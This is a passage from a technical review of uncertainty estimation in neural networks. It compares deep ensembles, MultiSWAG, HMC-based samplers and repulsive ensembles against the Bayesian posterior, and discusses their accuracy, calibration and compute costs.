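The dropout ensemble was also about as poorly calibrated as HMC. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error was 5.9% for HMC, 5.7% for the dropout ensemble and 2.8% for the plain ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the dropout ensemble was again closer to HMC than the plain ensemble was, but it was less accurate, at 76.3% against 78.5%.

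Their theory explains part of dropout's advantage. They write the ensemble as a mixture of very narrow Gaussians, where each dropout pattern adds components, and show that this extra randomness lowers the KL divergence between the approximation and the prior. But as they note, KL(q || p) can stay low when q misses important regions, so the argument does not guarantee better predictions.

The best kind of ensemble also depended on the problem. A small test compared ensembles of 1,024 networks with four HMC chains of 2,000 samples each, using a network with two hidden layers of ten units to classify points in a plane. Ordinary dropout did worse than the plain ensemble. A variant that randomly switches between two trained sets of weights, instead of switching units off, came about 10% closer to HMC than the plain ensemble on average, though the advantage shrank as the two classes overlapped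 more. MultiSWA again agreed with HMC less often than the plain ensemble on all three versions of the data.

### Nested sampling on a nine-parameter network

For very small networks, nested sampling can measure how much probability each mode holds. It starts with n points drawn from the prior, then repeatedly replaces the point with the lowest likelihood with a draw from the prior of higher likelihood. Each replacement multiplies the remaining share of the prior by about e^(−1/n). The evidence is the sum, over all discarded points, of each point's likelihood times the share of the prior lost with it. The same sum over the points in one mode gives that mode's contribution to the evidence.

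*Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yallup, Handley and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The network had to classify 220 noisy points around the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite corners in the same class. With a uniform prior, the sampler found 14 modes with at least a thousandth of the evidence of the largest mode.

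Most of these modes were symmetric copies. When Yallup and colleagues restricted the prior to exclude copies, only two modes remained, and the combined predictions stayed the same. The two modes represented different functions, one of which fitted the training data better while the other did better on new data from the same source. Combining the two, weighted by their evidence, produced a boundary between the classes that no single setting of the nine parameters could produce.

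The second mode alone had the best score on the new data, slightly better than the correctly weighted average of both modes, even though the posterior in this problem is known almost exactly.

Yallup and colleagues argue that an ensemble would almost certainly weight the two functions incorrectly, but they did not measure how often training reached each mode, so the size of the error is unknown. Nested sampling can handle only about 1,000 parameters, so this check can't be run on the image classifiers.

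The two distinct modes are consistent with the connected regions that Izmailov and colleagues found. A network with only nine parameters has far fewer ways to change gradually from one good function to another than a large network does. Rossi and colleagues likewise found lower barriers between wider networks.

### Samplers that start from trained networks

HMC often fails when it starts from random weights. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this on small regression problems with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that chooses its own step size and path length. In tanh networks with three hidden layers of 32 units, only 31% of the chains on one dataset and 39% on another predicted better than a linear model, and none did when the units were ReLU. Many of the failed chains got stuck almost immediately and stayed near their starting point.

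The proposed remedy is a Bayesian deep ensemble, which starts one sampling chain from each trained network. Each chain explores the region around weights that are already good, and the separate starting points make the samples more varied. MultiSWAG fits a Gaussian around each of its members, whereas these samples can follow the posterior's actual shape.

NUTS is still slow, because each sample can take up to 1,024 gradient evaluations. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a sampler that moves through the space of weights at constant speed and uses the gradient only to change direction. They left out the Metropolis correction, which requires smaller steps as the number of weights grows, and controlled the error by adjusting the step size. Each chain takes 60,000 steps with two gradient evaluations per step, so the amount of computation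 is known in advance.

The comparison used six regression datasets and networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. The table gives the test log-likelihood (higher is better) and the running time in minutes. The sampling times are in addition to the time for training the ensemble.

| Dataset | Deep ensemble | With NUTS | With microcanonical sampler | Ensemble training | NUTS | Microcanonical sampler |
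|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.024 | 0.558 | 0.612 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Bike sharing | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 | 5.7 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
| Concrete | −0.072 | 0.301 | 0.336 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Energy | 1.227 | 2.072 | 2.300 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Protein | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 | 12.4 | 152.9 | 19.5 |
| Yacht | 1.623 | 2.674 | 2.859 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The microcanonical sampler had the best log-likelihood on every dataset and was eight to nine times as fast as NUTS on the two largest. Some of the improvement over the deep ensemble may come from compensating for poorly trained members. On the energy data, sampling lowered the ensemble's root-mean-square error from 0.120 to 0.034, but an ensemble of tanh networks of the same size had reached 0.043 in the 2024 study.

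Larger classifiers give further evidence on whether one chain is enough. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Sommer and colleagues tested two convolutional networks:

| Number of weights | One chain | Deep ensemble | Several chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,452 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| 61,706 | 91.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% |

In the larger network, a single chain was as accurate as the whole ensemble, with about the same log-likelihood, but it was far behind in the smaller network. One would expect this if larger networks have better connected posteriors, although the two networks also differed in design.

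These samplers need the gradient over the full dataset at every step, which takes too much computation for large problems. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted the microcanonical sampler to small batches. They proved that batch noise biases the samples when it is stronger in some directions than in others. To reduce the bias, they rescaled each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. The sampler also rejects any step with an unusually large energy error, and without this check it failed badly on large networks.

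The small-batch version came close to the full-batch one on three regression datasets when both made the same number of passes through the data, although a gap remained on the energy data, with log-likelihoods of 2.02 and 2.20. The larger tests used a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 22 million on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Log-likelihood | Imagenette accuracy | Log-likelihood |
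|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.0% | −0.303 | 76.9% | −0.986 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.4% | −0.258 | 76.4% | −0.782 |
| Small-batch microcanonical | 91.4% | −0.260 | 77.3% | −0.771 |

Both samplers improved the log-likelihood over the deep ensemble, and the new method was about level with cyclical SGLD on CIFAR-10. However, the deep ensemble was a weak baseline by usual standards. A plain ensemble of smaller ResNet-20s did better in tests by Seligmann and colleagues, with a log-likelihood of −0.174 on CIFAR-10, probably because of differences in training. The gains over a stronger ensemble could be smaller.

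Sommer and colleagues had no HMC reference for these large networks, so the scores do not show whether the samples are closer to the posterior. Their rescaling is also approximate and leaves some bias. If the chains stay near their starting points, they also keep the ensemble's equal weighting of modes, even if each chain samples its surroundings accurately.

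## Do ensembles represent the posterior? Collapse among members and repulsion between them

On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than mean-field inference's were. That comparison does not show what an ensemble converges to as it grows, and researchers disagree about whether to call the method Bayesian.

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that deep ensembles are more Bayesian than most methods called Bayesian. Every practical method for neural networks only approximates the Bayesian model average, so Wilson and Izmailov rank methods by how closely they approximate it. Because users can usually run only 10 to 100 networks, they treat the average as a numerical integration problem that calls for networks whose weights fit the data well and whose functions differ from one another. Separate training runs produce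 such networks. Random draws from the posterior could give a worse approximation, because several of them might be redundant.

They also answer a list of objections:

- Deep ensembles have a prior, since weight decay acts as one.
- They do not converge to the posterior as members are added, but neither do the Laplace approximation and Gaussian variational inference.
- Equal weights are reasonable, because different runs reach similar losses and the posterior has a similar shape around each solution.
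- Some ensembling methods combine hypotheses permanently, whereas a Bayesian average settles on one hypothesis as data accumulate. Deep ensembles settle in the same way, and Monte Carlo dropout does not.

The defence of equal weights is the weakest of these. Wilson and Izmailov call the need for unequal weights "absurd" from the perspective of numerical integration. But numerical integration normally weights each point by the share of the integral it represents, so equal weights are right only if each network represents the same posterior mass.

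### What the random starts decide

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out what distribution a deep ensemble samples from. They replace the search for one good setting of the weights with a search for a distribution Q over weights that minimises

L(Q) = ∫ ℓ(w) dQ(w) + λ D(Q, P),

where ℓ is the training loss, P is a reference distribution and D is a regulariser that penalises distance from P. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, P is the prior, D is the KL divergence and λ = 1, the minimiser is the weight posterior.

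One can minimise L by representing Q as a set of points and moving each point in the direction that lowers L fastest. With λ = 0, the points do not interact, and each one follows the gradient of its own loss. This is a deep ensemble trained with very small steps. Weight decay adds the negative log prior to ℓ, which supplies only part of the missing KL regulariser. The KL term also favours a spread-out Q, and nothing in ordinary training does this.

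Let Q₀ be the distribution of the random starts, m_i the local minima, and Θ_i the basin of m_i. Wild and colleagues prove that each member's distribution converges to

Q_∞ = Σ_i Q₀(Θ_i) δ(w − m_i),

so the weight of each minimum is the share of random starts that fall in its basin. The proof follows a single path of descent. The loss never rises along the path and grows without limit far from the origin, so the path stays in a bounded region. A condition on how flat the loss can be, the Łojasiewicz inequality, makes the path settle at one point. If that point is a minimum, the probability of ending there equals the probability of starting in its basin.

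The theorem assumes that the starts fall in the basin of some minimum with probability one. Wild and colleagues state that this holds for any Q₀ with a density, but their conditions do not guarantee it. The loss w⁴/4 + w³/3 meets the conditions and has the gradient w²(w + 1), so every start above zero descends to w = 0 and stops there, although the only minimum is at −1. The claim does hold if the loss must also curve downwards in some direction at every stationary point that isn't a minimum, and this requirement doesn't change the role of the starts.

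Two other simplifications matter more in practice. The theorem assumes separate, countable minima, whereas those of a deep network usually form continuous sets. Wild and colleagues write that the dependence on Q₀ remains in that case. The theorem also omits minibatch noise, which can move a training run from one basin to another.

A model with one weight shows how large the error can be. Let −log p(w | D) be, up to a constant, (w − 0.5)²/0.02 for w below 1 and (w − 3)²/0.32 above it. The two pieces meet at w = 1, forming a barrier 12.5 nats high. Each ensemble member starts at a weight drawn from a standard Gaussian.

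| | Left basin | Right basin |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the posterior within the basin | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Posterior mass | 20% | 80% |
| Share of random starts | 84% | 16% |

If the left solution gives some class a probability of 0.1 and the right one gives it 0.9, the Bayesian model average is 0.74. As members are added, a deep ensemble converges to 0.23 instead. Both minima have exactly the same loss, so similar losses are not enough to justify weighting the runs equally.

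If more data then deepened the right basin by 3 nats without moving the boundary, that basin's posterior share would rise to 98.8%, but 84% of the ensemble members would still end up in the left basin. Deep ensembles therefore settle on one hypothesis as data accumulate only if the poorer minima disappear or their basins shrink.

With few members, though, a moderate error in the basin weights may not matter. The right-basin share among ten exact posterior samples would have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so an ensemble whose basin shares were off by five or ten points would do about as well. Nobody knows whether the error is that small in large networks, because nobody can measure the posterior mass of their basins.

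Wild and colleagues tested whether correcting the objective helps. Adding noise to every training step gives a Langevin ensemble, which converges to the posterior if it runs forever. A further version, which adds a force that pushes members apart, converges to the minimiser of its own objective, not to the usual posterior. On eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the best test log-likelihood on three, the Langevin ensemble on three and the repulsive version on two.

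They attribute this to the minima far outnumbering the members. On a test loss with 2,000 minima, they ran each method with 20 members, using the same starting points. The members ended in the same minima with every method, and 16 of the 20 were alone in theirs. Noise moves a member around its basin, but the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height.

Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense". Wilson and Izmailov accept that it does not converge to the posterior as it grows, but they judge it by its predictions at practical sizes, so much of the dispute is over what to call "Bayesian".

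### Wide networks and vanishing disagreement

Ensemble members can also end up alike. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, cite experiments by Geiger and colleagues in which an ensemble's test error approached a single network's as the number of parameters grew. They suggest that larger networks depend less on their starting point. A run can get stuck in a local minimum only where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which becomes less likely as the number of directions increases.

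Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analyse this in a simplified model, the random feature regressor

h(x) = (1/√D) Σ_i θ_i φ(ω_i, x).

The random-feature model resembles a network with one hidden layer of D units, where the incoming weights ω_i stay at their random starting values and training adjusts only the output weights θ_i. Because D exceeds the number of training examples N, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Ensemble members share the same data and differ only in their random features.

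If the features are Gaussian, the variance between members at an input x is

Var[h(x)] = r²(x) × ‖h_∞‖² / (D − N − 1).

Here h_∞ is the prediction of an infinitely wide model, and ‖h_∞‖² measures how complicated h_∞ is. The factor r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that describes the Bayesian version of the infinitely wide model. As D grows, the variance between members goes to zero, but r²(x) does not change.

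For targets typical of the Gaussian process, ‖h_∞‖² is about N. With six training points, the ensemble's standard deviation is therefore 18% of the Bayesian one at 200 features and 5.5% at 2,000. The members of a very wide ensemble thus make nearly the same predictions even where the data do not determine the answer.

With more realistic features, the ensemble's variance need not be proportional to r²(x). Dern and colleagues plotted both for ReLU features, again with six points and 200 features, and the curves had clearly different shapes. They interpret the variance between members as a measure of how much a prediction would change if the model were much wider.

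Dern and colleagues' main theorem states that, under weak conditions on the features, an infinite ensemble of such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. This is true for Gaussian features, but the conditions don't guarantee exact equality in general. In one counterexample, there is a single training point with target 1, where each feature equals 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a test point where every feature equals 1. With two features per model, the ensemble's average prediction is 0.675, whereas the infinitely wide model predicts 0.6. The gap shrinks roughly as 0.1/D, where D is the number of features per model, and is about 0.0005 at 200 features, so the practical conclusion still holds. Dern and colleagues also show that a small penalty on the size of θ changes the relationship only slightly.

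This result raises the question of whether to divide a fixed number of parameters among several models or put them all in one. With Gaussian features, both choices give the same prediction on average and differ only in variance. With N training points, the variance is proportional to 1/(M(D − N − 1)) for M models with D features each, and to 1/(MD − N − 1) for one model with all MD features. For six training points and ten models of 200 features, the ensemble's variance is 3% higher than the single model's. With ten features per model, it is three times as high. Dern and colleagues found a similar equivalence in trained networks with three layers of 256 units. On 12,000 California house prices, ensembles had nearly the same error as single larger networks of equal total size.

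The theory leaves out feature learning, since the hidden layer never changes, and practical networks may be far from the limit. Kim and colleagues' small language-model ensemble beat their prediction for a single model of unlimited size, and disagreement between seeds shrinks only slowly as language models grow.

### Members that start from one pretrained model

Fine-tuning removes most of the randomness that the theorem of Wild and colleagues depends on. If every member starts from the same pretrained weights, Q₀ is a single point, and without noise all members descend to the same minimum. They can then differ only through the order of the data, dropout and any newly initialised layers. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, note that plain ensembles therefore get worse when built from pretrained models.

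The fine-tuning experiments with DistilBERT and LLaMA-2 fit this, since combining ordinary runs did not improve accuracy. But ensembling did help image classifiers that started from the same pretrained weights, so small sources of randomness can be enough for ensembling to help.

### Deriving a repulsive update

D'Angelo and Fortuin propose to make the members push one another apart, with a force chosen so that the ensemble approaches the posterior. Suppose that q is the current distribution of the members and that a member at w moves with velocity v(w). The KL divergence from the posterior then changes at the rate

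d KL(q || p)/dt = ∫ q(w) v(w) · ∇[log q(w) − log p(w | D)] dw.

It falls fastest, for a given average squared speed, if v points against the gradient in the brackets:

v(w) = ∇ log p(w | D) − ∇ log q(w).

With this choice, the rate is −∫ q ‖∇ log q − ∇ log p‖² dw, which is negative until q matches the posterior. The first term of v is the usual training gradient, which does not depend on the unknown evidence. The second term moves members away from regions where they are crowded.

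With n members, q is a set of points and has no gradient, so D'Angelo and Fortuin smooth it. They place a kernel, such as k(w, w′) = exp(−‖w − w′‖²/h), on every member and average. The resulting update is

w_i ← w_i + ε [ ∇ log p(w_i | D) − Σ_j ∇_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j) / Σ_j k(w_i, w_j) ].

For this kernel, the gradient of k(w_i, w_j) points from member i towards member j, so subtracting it pushes the two members apart. The denominator turns the sum into the gradient of a log density, as the derivation requires. With one member, the repulsion is zero and the update is ordinary training.

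If the posterior is a standard Gaussian in one dimension, two members trained without repulsion both end at zero. With h = 1, the repulsive update moves them to −0.52 and 0.52. No value of h moves them more than 0.53 from zero, so two members still understate the posterior's standard deviation of 1.

The ensemble is guaranteed to reach the posterior only if it has infinitely many members and the kernel narrows as they are added. With h fixed at 1, even an infinite ensemble would have a variance of 0.5 in this example, because the kernel makes the members look more spread out than they are. Estimating a density this way in a space of millions of weights would take far more members than is feasible.

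Repulsion of this kind also does little to correct the share of members in each basin. If the other members stay still, member i moves as though its loss had an extra term, log Σ_j k(w_i, w_j). Kernel values lie between 0 and 1, and a member's kernel value with itself is 1, so this term lies between 0 and log n. With ten members, the repulsion therefore cannot push a member over a barrier higher than 2.3 nats. Crossing the 12.5-nat barrier in the two-basin example would take about 270,000 members. The members of a small repulsive ensemble will usually stay in the basins where they started, much as Wild and colleagues observed with their own version.

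### Repulsion between functions

The distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how much the networks differ. The two-unit tanh network described earlier computes the same function after its units swap places, although the two weight vectors are 5.1 apart. With h = 1, the kernel between them is about 5 × 10⁻¹², so the update treats two copies of the same function as well separated.

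D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also define the kernel on the networks' outputs. They compute the attraction and the repulsion for the outputs on a batch of training inputs, then multiply the result by the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights to get the change in weights. Copies with different weights but the same outputs now have a distance of zero. This version needs the gradient of a prior over functions. A prior over weights implies a prior over functions but gives no formula for it, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate the gradient from samples. One can also specify a prior over functions directly, for example as a Gaussian process.

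They compared the methods with HMC on two toy problems. In a regression with two clusters of data, the plain ensemble and all the weight-space methods were overconfident between the clusters, while the function-space methods closely resembled HMC. In a classification problem with two inputs, only their function-space versions were uncertain far from the data. They judged both results from plots and did not measure how far each method was from HMC.

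The regression result conflicts with that of Wilson and Izmailov, whose plain ensemble was about as uncertain as HMC in the gaps in the data. Such tests differ in their networks, priors and noise levels, so neither result shows how plain ensembles behave in general.

For images, D'Angelo and Fortuin had no HMC reference and compared test scores. They trained on Fashion-MNIST, with handwritten digits as unfamiliar inputs, and on CIFAR-10, with house numbers. The table covers the plain ensemble and the smoothing method derived above:

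| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | AUROC from entropy | AUROC from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | 91.1% | 0.129 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| Fashion-MNIST, weight repulsion | 91.2% | 0.128 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Fashion-MNIST, function repulsion | 91.3% | 0.125 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 85.6% | 0.277 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10, weight repulsion | 85.9% | 0.276 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
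| CIFAR-10, function repulsion | 84.9% | 0.282 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

Weight repulsion made very little difference on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. Function repulsion helped on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy and made entropy, which measures how spread out the ensemble's averaged prediction is, a worse signal of unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods improved accuracy over plain ensembles, but their CIFAR-10 figures for function repulsion contradict this.

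Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023) write in *Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* that neither kind of repulsion had significantly improved on plain ensembles. Steger and colleagues report that function-space methods often do worse in both accuracy and uncertainty. Both groups attribute these results to the use of training inputs, where the correct labels are known. Members can disagree there only if some of them fit the data less well, whereas a useful ensemble agrees at the data and disagrees elsewhere.

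### Forced diversity in large classifiers

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2023) studies on a larger scale how forcing ensemble members to disagree can hurt performance. It measures diversity as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, so more diversity lowers the ensemble's loss only if the members' average loss rises by less than the diversity does.

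They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four terms in the training loss that could reward or penalise disagreement among members. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18 and wider or deeper designs. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the small-network ensembles. It made 61% of the large-network ensembles worse and had no statistically significant effect on 29%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18s fell from 71.5% to 71.1% with a moderate reward and to 70.2% with a strong one.

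Penalising disagreement produced the opposite pattern. It hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ones did as well or better with the penalty.

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to confident, correct predictions, which large networks make on most images. If three members all give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's loss on that image is 0.01. Lowering one member's probability to 0.70 makes the members more diverse but raises the loss to 0.11. A training term that encourages disagreement cannot act only on the images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. In their tests, the term increased disagreement mostly on images that a plain ensemble classified correctly.

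This explanation implies that regression should be different, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Encouraging diversity did improve large regression ensembles. Training that discourages extreme confidence also reduced the harm to classifiers.

The quality of an ensemble's members also mattered more than their diversity. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles of four networks from a pool of trained models. Mixing architectures of similar quality helped slightly, but the best ensembles combined the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions.

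These experiments do not directly test D'Angelo and Fortuin's update. Abe and colleagues left out repulsion between weights, features and gradients, and they chose the strength of the diversity term freely, whereas the derivation from KL divergence fixes it. Their argument still applies to function-space repulsion on training images, which also separates predictions where the members should agree. But the argument is about predictive performance, which can get worse even as an ensemble moves closer to the posterior.

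### Repulsion away from the training labels

Newer methods try to make members disagree without worsening the fit. Trinh and colleagues apply the repulsion to input gradients, which measure how a network's output for the correct class changes as each pixel changes. Members can have different gradients and still fit every label, just as two curves can pass through the same point with different slopes. For images, different gradients mean members rely on different features. The kernel compares only the directions of the gradients and repels more strongly along directions in which the training images vary most.

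On image classification, the method clearly outperformed plain ensembles in accuracy and calibration when the inputs were corrupted. Training takes about three times as long. With ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, one pass through the data took 101 seconds instead of 31. A fair comparison would be a plain ensemble three times as large, which would take about the same time to train.

There is also less reason to think the method approximates the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin's guarantee holds only if the repulsion converges to the gradient of log q as members are added. A kernel on input gradients is a sensible measure of how networks differ, but it does not estimate the density of their weights.

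Steger and colleagues move function-space repulsion to unlabelled images from another source, such as Tiny ImageNet for a network trained on CIFAR-10. If no such images are available, they cut training images into patches and shuffle the patches, which destroys the shapes that the labels refer to. Members can disagree on these images without losing accuracy on the training data.

Steger and colleagues also replace the separate networks with one shared network that has several output layers, each acting as a member. This ensemble takes little computation, and it can start from a pretrained model because the repulsion separates the output layers even when everything beneath them is identical. If the pretrained network's features distinguish different inputs, retraining only the output layers is enough. They report competitive results in detecting unfamiliar inputs and in calibration on shifted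 data.

The shared network limits how the members' predictions can differ. If its features omit something that distinguishes two inputs, no output layer can recover it. The choice of unlabelled images also largely determines where the ensemble is uncertain. This can be useful when someone knows what kinds of unfamiliar input to expect, but the uncertainty then reflects their choice as well as the data. Gillis and Trappenberg, whose 2026 survey includes this method, still treat the plain deep ensemble as the gold standard and find that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from ensembles of complete, separately parameterised networks.

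## Cost, instability and use in scientific work

An ensemble of complete networks multiplies the storage required and the compute needed for training and prediction. MultiSWAG adds considerably to the storage and prediction compute. These demands can make the method impractical for a large image classifier, but they hardly matter for a scientific model with a few thousand weights.

### Memory and prediction time

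The larger of the wide ResNets that Jordahn and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 36.5 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one copy takes 146 MB, and a plain ensemble of ten takes about 1.5 GB.

For each member, MultiSWAG stores the mean, the variances and the last r deviations from the mean. Jordahn and colleagues used r = 25 for this network, which makes 27 copies per member:

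10 × 27 × 146 MB ≈ 39 GB.

The same memory would hold 270 plain networks. Dropping the deviations would reduce the total to 2.9 GB, with two copies per member, but would also lose all correlations between weights. At rank 100, which Jordahn and colleagues used for their smaller networks, the total would be 149 GB.

With 20 draws from each Gaussian, a prediction takes 200 forward passes instead of 10. Each draw also requires multiplying the stored deviations by random numbers, about 0.9 billion multiplications at rank 25. Jordahn and colleagues therefore give MultiSWAG's prediction time as proportional to S × P × R, where S is the total number of draws, P the number of parameters and R the rank. For a plain ensemble of K networks, the time is proportional to K × P. By these formulas MultiSWAG takes 500 times as long here, but only if every input gets fresh draws. When many inputs share the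 same 200 draws, the ratio falls towards 20.

In a network with batch normalisation, the normalisation statistics must also be recomputed for every draw. Doing this with the full CIFAR-10 training set means passing 50,000 images through each of the 200 networks, or 10 million forward passes. Predicting the 10,000 test images takes 2 million. Using a random tenth of the training images, as Maddox and colleagues did on ImageNet, would reduce the 10 million to 1 million.

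A user can avoid repeating this work by drawing the networks once and saving them with their statistics. The 200 saved networks take 29 GB, less than the Gaussians, because each member has 20 draws while its Gaussian takes the space of 27 networks. The saved networks form an ordinary ensemble in ten tight clusters.

### Training time and tuning

Wilson and Izmailov proposed MultiSWAG as an improvement on deep ensembles that needs no extra training time. This is true if the snapshots come from the end of a training schedule that the ensemble would run anyway and a good learning rate for that phase is already known. Jordahn and colleagues instead started from fully trained networks and continued at a constant learning rate. They tried 21 rates on each network and described this tuning as resource-intensive.

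| Passes through the training data | Smaller ResNet | Larger ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training one plain network (at most) | 100 | 200 |
| One SWAG run | 100 | 25 |
| SWAG runs at 21 learning rates | 2,100 | 525 |
| Training and tuning one SWAG model | 2,200 | 725 |

The compute needed for ten tuned SWAG models could train 220 plain networks of the smaller kind or 36 of the larger. Plain ensembles of ten or more usually predicted ordinary test data better, so tuning on this scale is hard to justify for predicting such data.

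Tuning would take less compute if the rate were chosen on one of the larger networks and reused for the other nine. This would add 750 passes to the 2,000 needed for a plain ensemble, an increase of 38%. Jordahn and colleagues tuned every network separately, so their results do not show how much performance a shared rate would lose.

### Sources of instability

The width of each Gaussian depends on the constant learning rate, and good rates seem to differ greatly between problems. Jordahn and colleagues searched between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹ for images and text, but between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶ for molecules.

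The evidence for sensitivity to this rate is mostly indirect. Jordahn and colleagues report scores only at the selected rates, so their results don't show how quickly performance worsens at higher or lower ones. But they found that shrinking the Gaussians usually improved their ensembles, and the MultiSWAG model of Seligmann and colleagues was strongly underconfident on CIFAR-10. Both results suggest that a poorly chosen width substantially worsens performance.

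Jordahn and colleagues avoided the trouble with batch normalisation by using filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately. When they repeated some experiments with batch normalisation, the networks predicted better. On CIFAR-100, the negative log-likelihood of a single plain network was 0.949 with batch normalisation and 1.022 without it. For ensembles of 20, the figures were 0.672 and 0.755, a difference of 0.083, which is larger than the 0.062 by which SWAG improved a single network. The repeated experiments covered plain networks and last-layer methods but not SWAG, so they do not show whether MultiSWAG with refreshed statistics would keep the advantage.

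Extra training can also make an overfitted network worse. On SST-2, the set of labelled sentences, replacing a single network's weights with the mean of its SWAG snapshots raised its negative log-likelihood from 0.412 to 0.486 and its calibration error from 3.3% to 8.9%. With 20 members, the ensemble of means still had a worse negative log-likelihood than the plain ensemble, at 0.420 against 0.388. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that their small transformer, trained from scratch on little data, was already prone to overfitting and that further gradient steps made this worse. The original training stopped early, when the validation score was best, and the constant-rate phase may have undone that protection. The evidence is thin because the effect appeared on one dataset with one architecture, and nobody tested the explanation.

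Small ensembles also vary from one set of training runs to another. The standard errors that Jordahn and colleagues report for the molecular data imply that the prediction error of a single plain network had a standard deviation of about 8% of its average. That figure fell to 3% with five members and 1% with 20, although the 1% is too low because the large ensembles shared many networks. SWAG reduced the average error of a single network by 8%, so someone who compared one plain network with one SWAG model from a different training run could easily conclude that SWAG made no difference or did harm. This variation comes from training, whereas the jumps that Sheng and colleagues proved for the mean-field optimum would occur even with a perfect optimiser.

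### Cheaper substitutes

Cheaper methods save computation by sharing something between members, and they usually lose some of the differences that make an ensemble useful.

The table gives approximate costs for the network with 36.5 million parameters, with ten members where the method has members:

| Method | Training runs | Storage | Full forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 1.5 GB | 10 |
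| MultiSWAG, rank 25 | 10, plus tuning | 39 GB | 200 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | 1.5 GB | 10 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | 0.15 GB | 10 |
| Last-layer Laplace on one network | 1 | 0.15–0.31 GB | 1 |
| Distilled network | 11 | 0.15 GB | 1 |

A snapshot ensemble takes its members from successive learning-rate cycles of one run. This saves training time but not memory or prediction time. With ten cycles in a run of 200 epochs, each member has only 20 epochs to converge, and it starts from the previous member's weights instead of a random point. The members are therefore less diverse than separately trained networks.

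Cyclical sampling, which adds noise to a similar schedule, came closer to HMC's predictions than a deep ensemble did, although its cycles produced functions that varied less than those from separate runs. The cycles must also run one after another, whereas the members of a deep ensemble can train in parallel on different machines.

BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing weights. If W is a layer's shared weight matrix, member k uses

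W_k = W ⊙ (r_k s_kᵀ),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and r_k and s_k are two vectors that belong to that member. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ten members need 1.02 million numbers instead of 10 million. But they can differ only by rescaling the rows and columns of the same matrix, which may be why their predictions are so alike.

Other designs, such as the repulsive last layers of Steger and colleagues, share the early layers among members and have the same limit on how much the members can disagree. If the shared layers hold 90% of the weights, ten members take 1.9 times the memory of one network.

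The last-layer Laplace approximation, which Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues review in *Laplace Redux* (2021), keeps the earlier layers fixed. They turn each input x into a list of features φ(x). If Σ is the covariance of the weights leading to one output, the variance of that output is

φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x).

Two inputs with the same features therefore get the same prediction and the same uncertainty, even if the inputs themselves are very different. Because the earlier layers do not change, the batch normalisation statistics do not need to be recomputed.

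The last layer's covariance matrix can still be large if the layer has many outputs. In the 36.5-million-parameter network, the last layer has 6,410 weights, so its full covariance matrix has 41 million entries, slightly more than the number of parameters in the network. The smaller ResNet has 25,700 last-layer weights when it classifies CIFAR-100. Their full covariance matrix takes 2.6 GB, although the network takes only about 11 MB. Daxberger and colleagues describe a more compact form that builds the matrix from two small ones, one for the features and one for the outputs. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, these have about 75,000 entries in total.

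Tuning matters here too. The width of the prior has to suit the way the method makes predictions, either by sampling last-layer weights or by the formula that divides each output according to its variance. Jordahn and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with a single network:

| Width tuned with | Predictions made with | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sampling | 0.208 | 1.8% |
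| Formula | Formula | 0.201 | 1.6% |
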